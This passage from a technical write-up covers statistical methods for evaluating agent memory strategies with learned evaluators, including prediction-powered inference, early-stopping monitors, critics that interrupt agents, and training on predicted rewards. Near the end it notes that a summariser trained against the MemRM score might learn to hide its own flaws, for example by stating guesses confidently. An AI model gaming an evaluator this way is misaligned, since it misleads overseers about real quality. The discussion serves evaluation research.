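| True share of SAFE events | 0.90 | 0.80 |
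| Share of SAFE events accepted | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share of HARMFUL events accepted | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of all events accepted | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |

B's acceptance rate is 19 points higher than A's, although A is actually better by 10 points. The gate is still of some use on both strategies, and even under A, 98% of the compressions it accepts are SAFE. The problem is that it rejects 40% of A's SAFE compressions, perhaps because their format is unfamiliar. Scoring more events doesn't help. With 1,000 events per strategy, the difference between the acceptance rates has a standard error of only 0.02, so the team would almost always choose B.

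The earlier formula for estimating a base rate from acceptance rates works for A if the team knows the gate's rates on A. It then gives (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.90, but with the rates from B it gives 0.56. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. The team still needs labelled events from A to measure the gate's rates there.

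### Adding the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that measures the average error directly. The gate scores a large number N of events that nobody has labelled. The team also picks n events at random, lets the agent finish them, and compares the outcomes with the gate's verdicts:

estimate = average of f over the N unlabelled events + average of (Y − f) over the n labelled events

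Here f is the verdict (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and Y is the outcome (1 for SAFE, 0 for HARMFUL). Among 50 labelled events from A, about 45 will be SAFE and the gate will accept 27 or 28. The average error is then about 0.35, so the estimate for A is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90. The estimate for B is 0.74 + 0.06 = 0.80, so A ranks above B.

The estimate is right on average, however bad the gate is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled events come from the same distribution and nobody has trained or tuned the gate on them. A team that labels only accepted compressions, or only short runs because they cost less, breaks the first condition.

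How much the gate helps depends on the standard error:

SE = √( Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N )

If a better gate were wrong on only 3% of events from A, with the errors split evenly between the two directions, the residual Y − f would have a variance of 0.03 and the verdicts a variance of 0.09. With 50 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled events, the standard error would be √(0.03/50 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.026. The 50 rollouts alone would give √(0.09/50) = 0.042, and matching 0.026 without the gate would take about 130 rollouts.

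The original gate is wrong on 37% of A's events. The correction removes its bias, but the residual varies widely between events, with a variance of about 0.25. This raises the standard error to 0.07, compared with 0.04 for the same 50 rollouts without the gate, so the team would have done better to ignore the gate.

### Weighting the gate's verdicts

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this loss by giving the verdicts a weight λ:

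estimate = average of Y (labelled) + λ · [average of f (unlabelled) − average of f (labelled)]

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [ (1 + n/N) · Var(f) ]

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the rollouts. The team estimates the covariance from the labelled events, so the weight shrinks when verdicts and outcomes are weakly correlated. For A, the covariance is 0.045 and the verdict variance is 0.2475, which gives a weight of λ = 0.17.

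| | A, original gate | B, original gate | A, better gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of verdict and outcome | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| SE, 50 rollouts alone | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| SE, unweighted correction | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Best weight | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| SE, weighted correction | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Equivalent number of rollouts | 55 | 101 | 148 |

The last row follows from a formula for the effective number of labelled events. If ρ is the correlation between verdict and outcome, n labelled events combined with N unlabelled ones are equivalent to n / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)] labelled events alone. Even with unlimited unlabelled events, doubling the effective number requires a correlation of about 0.71.

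Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the weighting on 1,596 satellite observations of Amazon deforestation. When they treated most of the observations as labelled, the unweighted correction did worse than the labels alone, and the weighted version did better than both. Their proof that weighting never does worse than the labels alone holds only for large samples. Fifty events from A contain about five HARMFUL ones, so the estimated weight would be uncertain.

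A saturated gate, like MemRM on trajectories from Qwen3.6-Thinking, causes no harm here. If the gate rejects everything, its verdicts cancel out and the estimate depends only on the rollouts.

With 50 labelled events per strategy, the rollouts alone would rank A above B about 92% of the time. The unweighted correction lowers this to 88%, and the weighted one raises it to 96%. Detecting the ten-point difference at the 5% level with 80% power takes 196 labelled events per strategy without the gate and about 132 with it. These numbers assume independent events. With six events per task, the design effect used earlier would multiply the number of events needed by 3.5, and the team should pick whole tasks at random.

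Several groups have adopted the method for evaluating AI models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the weighted formula to combine human judgements with automatic scores, and *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) takes cost into account. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning sample sizes. No one seems to have published an application to memory strategies.

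### What the unlabelled events cost

Prediction-powered inference relies on cheap unlabelled events. MemRM reads the strategy's summary and the agent's next action, so each event requires replaying the earlier commands and calling both the summariser and the agent. If those two models together read about 22,000 tokens per event, the same as MemRM's median input, 1,000 events cost about $66 in input tokens at MemGym's price, or as much as 31 coding rollouts. The team therefore saves a modest amount on B, where the gate adds the equivalent of 51 rollouts, but loses money on A, where it adds the equivalent of five.

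At these prices and sample sizes, the gate pays for itself if its verdicts correlate with the outcomes at 0.64 or higher. The real break-even point is probably higher, because finishing a run from its compression point costs less than a whole rollout. Observation masking would lower the break-even point because it needs no summariser.

An evaluator that reads complete runs saves nothing if automatic tests determine the outcome, because the team has already paid for the run. An early-stopping evaluator such as EarlyEval saves the remainder of each run it stops. On SWE-bench Verified, its false successes and false failures partly cancel out, raising the average solve rate by only about 0.8 points. This helps explain why only three of the 16 agents changed rank, each by one place. However, Shi and colleagues trained it on other agents' runs of the same benchmark, so the tasks were not new to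 it. On new tasks, a team could let a random tenth of the runs it would have stopped continue to the end, and use their real outcomes to correct the average.

### How accurate a score must be to stop a run

Real rollouts can later correct the classifier's average, but they can't recover a good run that a monitor has already stopped. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how accurate such a monitor needs to be by replaying recorded coding runs under fixed token budgets and counting how many different tasks each policy solved.

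One policy chose tasks without inspecting the runs. It started with the tasks that had the highest expected success per token, using another model's results to estimate success. With a budget of 2 million tokens and Qwen3.6-35B as the agent model, it solved 167 tasks, compared with 53 for an agent that worked through the tasks in turn and 173 for a policy given the true success rates. All the policies that considered token use took each task's average from the full recordings, which a team facing new tasks would not have.

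With Laguna-XS.2 as the agent model, a policy that stopped unpromising runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation by difficulty, and no more than working through the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, with no statistically clear difference.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated monitors of known accuracy. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. When the monitor's errors fell mainly on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. Real monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, and began to help only at 25 million. A small budget probably goes mostly to easy tasks, where few runs fail, so stopping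 the failing ones saves few tokens.

A team that ran only easy tasks would solve more of them but get a biased measure of its strategy. It can still use difficulty to decide how to divide rollouts among tasks. If an agent solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, the team gets the most precise estimate of the overall success rate by using about 70% of the rollouts on the first half and weighting the two results equally.

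A monitor might also restart a run that is going badly. Shi and Assunção found that restarts could help considerably, since 42% of the variation in outcomes in their repeated runs came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue. But it is hard to know which runs to restart. In their invented example, a model succeeds 90% of the time on easy issues and 10% on hard ones. An alarm based on difficulty goes off on the hard issues, where a retry rarely works, and misses failures on the easy issues, where a retry would nearly always work. They found that real predictors don't measurably improve on predictions based on issue difficulty and model identity. They also cite a published system, Fail-Fast, whose restarts from scratch raised success by only 0.2 points.

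### When acting on an accurate score does harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) let a critic interrupt the agent. They trained the critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several documents) and GAIA. It predicted failure on held-out tasks with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run.

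| Benchmark and agent model | Success without critic | Best result with critic |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The AUROC of 0.94 pools steps from only 21 tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. But poor prediction is not the main cause of the damage. In one test on HotPotQA with Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded in 57% of runs without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded.

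If p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

The change is positive only if the failure rate p exceeds d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues found a failure rate of 89%, with r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold was therefore 82%, so they predicted a small gain. The full test of 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 points. The estimate of d was based on few runs because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded per pass.

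Choosing between finished runs avoids this problem. On HotPotQA, a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have added 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. A memory gate probably disrupts the agent less than undoing an action does, because rejecting a compression only returns the agent to its full context. A team can check this with the same kind of pilot by running the agent with and without the gate.

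### Training an agent on predicted rewards

Reinforcement learning needs far more rollouts than a benchmark does, so predicted outcomes could save more there. Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ²-bench with GRPO. In this method, the agent attempts each task several times, here 16, and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. After every step, Precog-RM compared the run with labelled runs of the same task to estimate its probability of success. If the estimate rose above a threshold or fell below one minus the threshold, the run stopped and the predicted outcome became its reward.

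In the table, the labelled runs come either from the current training run or from an earlier collection by a larger model. "Always finished" is the number of attempts per group that the classifier could not stop. The last column compares the improvement over the untrained model, which solved 20.8% of test tasks, with the improvement from ordinary training.

| Labelled runs | Threshold | Always finished | Compute saved | Tasks solved | Gain kept |
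|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | all 16 | – | 35.0% | 100% |
| Current | 0.80 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% | 104% |
| Current | 0.70 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% | 80% |
| Current | 0.70 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% | 85% |
| Current | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% | 70% |
| Earlier | 0.80 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% | 78% |
| Earlier | 0.70 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% | 53% |

The cautious setting saved 10.1% of runs with no visible loss in performance. Gill and colleagues report that the setting that saved 47.3% performed within one standard deviation of ordinary training, but each setting has only three seeds. The 3.1-point drop is about one standard error, so the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of about nine points. The savings also don't count the runs collected earlier, which numbered 16 per task, or up to 1,184 for the 74 training tasks, compared with 16,000 runs in ordinary training.

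The classifier can't score a task until it has labelled examples of both success and failure at that task. In simulations where 84% of the predictions were right, having labelled runs from the start nearly doubled the savings, from 24.5% to 47.5%. Recent runs also matter because the agent changes as it learns, so the system normally keeps only runs from a task's last three batches. Any attempts that are always run to completion guarantee new ones.

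Finished rollouts could also be used to correct the classifier's predicted rewards. Gill and colleagues made no correction because, in their simulations, the predictions understated the group's average reward by only 0.04 at a threshold of 0.80. That result is for a classifier trained on τ²-bench, and they warn against using a classifier on a domain absent from its training data.

### Why optimising a score exploits its errors

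Choosing the strategy with the highest score favours strategies that the evaluator overrates. Suppose ten strategies are all SAFE 80% of the time, and the evaluator's average for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten averages will be about 0.95. Correcting each average with rollouts until the standard error is 0.04 lowers the expected winning score to about 0.86, which is still too high. The team should therefore measure the winner again on rollouts that were not used to choose it.

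Training has a stronger effect because it can create errors that were rare before. Xu and colleagues propose using MemRM as a training reward as well as an evaluation tool. A summariser trained with this reward might learn to preserve what the agent needs. It might also learn to avoid signs of MemRM's six kinds of artificial damage, for example by stating guesses confidently in complete sentences. Either change would raise MemRM's average score.

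A correction measured before training doesn't protect against this, because the new summaries come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. The team has to keep running the agent to the end on a random sample of compressions during training. If the score rises but the outcomes don't improve, the team should stop training against that score.

### Deciding what to run

A team with an evaluator and a new strategy, agent model or domain can proceed as follows.

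1. **Decide what difference matters.** Near a 50% success rate, showing a three-point difference takes about 4,400 independent rollouts per strategy. Using the same tasks for both strategies lowers the number, and a good evaluator might halve it, but neither makes it small. Summarising changed MemGym's coding results by about that much or less, so the team may have to run everything or treat the strategies as tied.
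2. **Trust the score alone only on familiar ground.** The evaluator should have passed a held-out test at least as demanding as the new case, with good ranking and calibration within cohorts. Choosing the best of several finished patches demands little accuracy. Stopping runs demands far more, and interrupting them requires a pilot.
3. **Otherwise, finish about 50 randomly chosen events from the new strategy.** They should carry the label that the team cares about, and the number should be larger if several events come from one task. If the correlation between score and outcome is well above the break-even point, score more events and apply the weighted correction. If it is lower, report the rollouts alone.
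4. **Retrain if the correlation is low and many comparisons lie ahead.** The training data must include the new domain. An evaluator as good as the gate on strategy B would roughly halve the labelled rollouts in each later comparison, so the cost of new training data comes back only with repeated use. The new evaluator then starts again at step 2, with tasks it has never seen.
5. **Run everything for a one-off comparison in an unfamiliar domain, and for any final result.** The same applies when outcomes are so lopsided that 50 events contain only one or two failures, because the error of the score is then as hard to measure as the failure rate itself.
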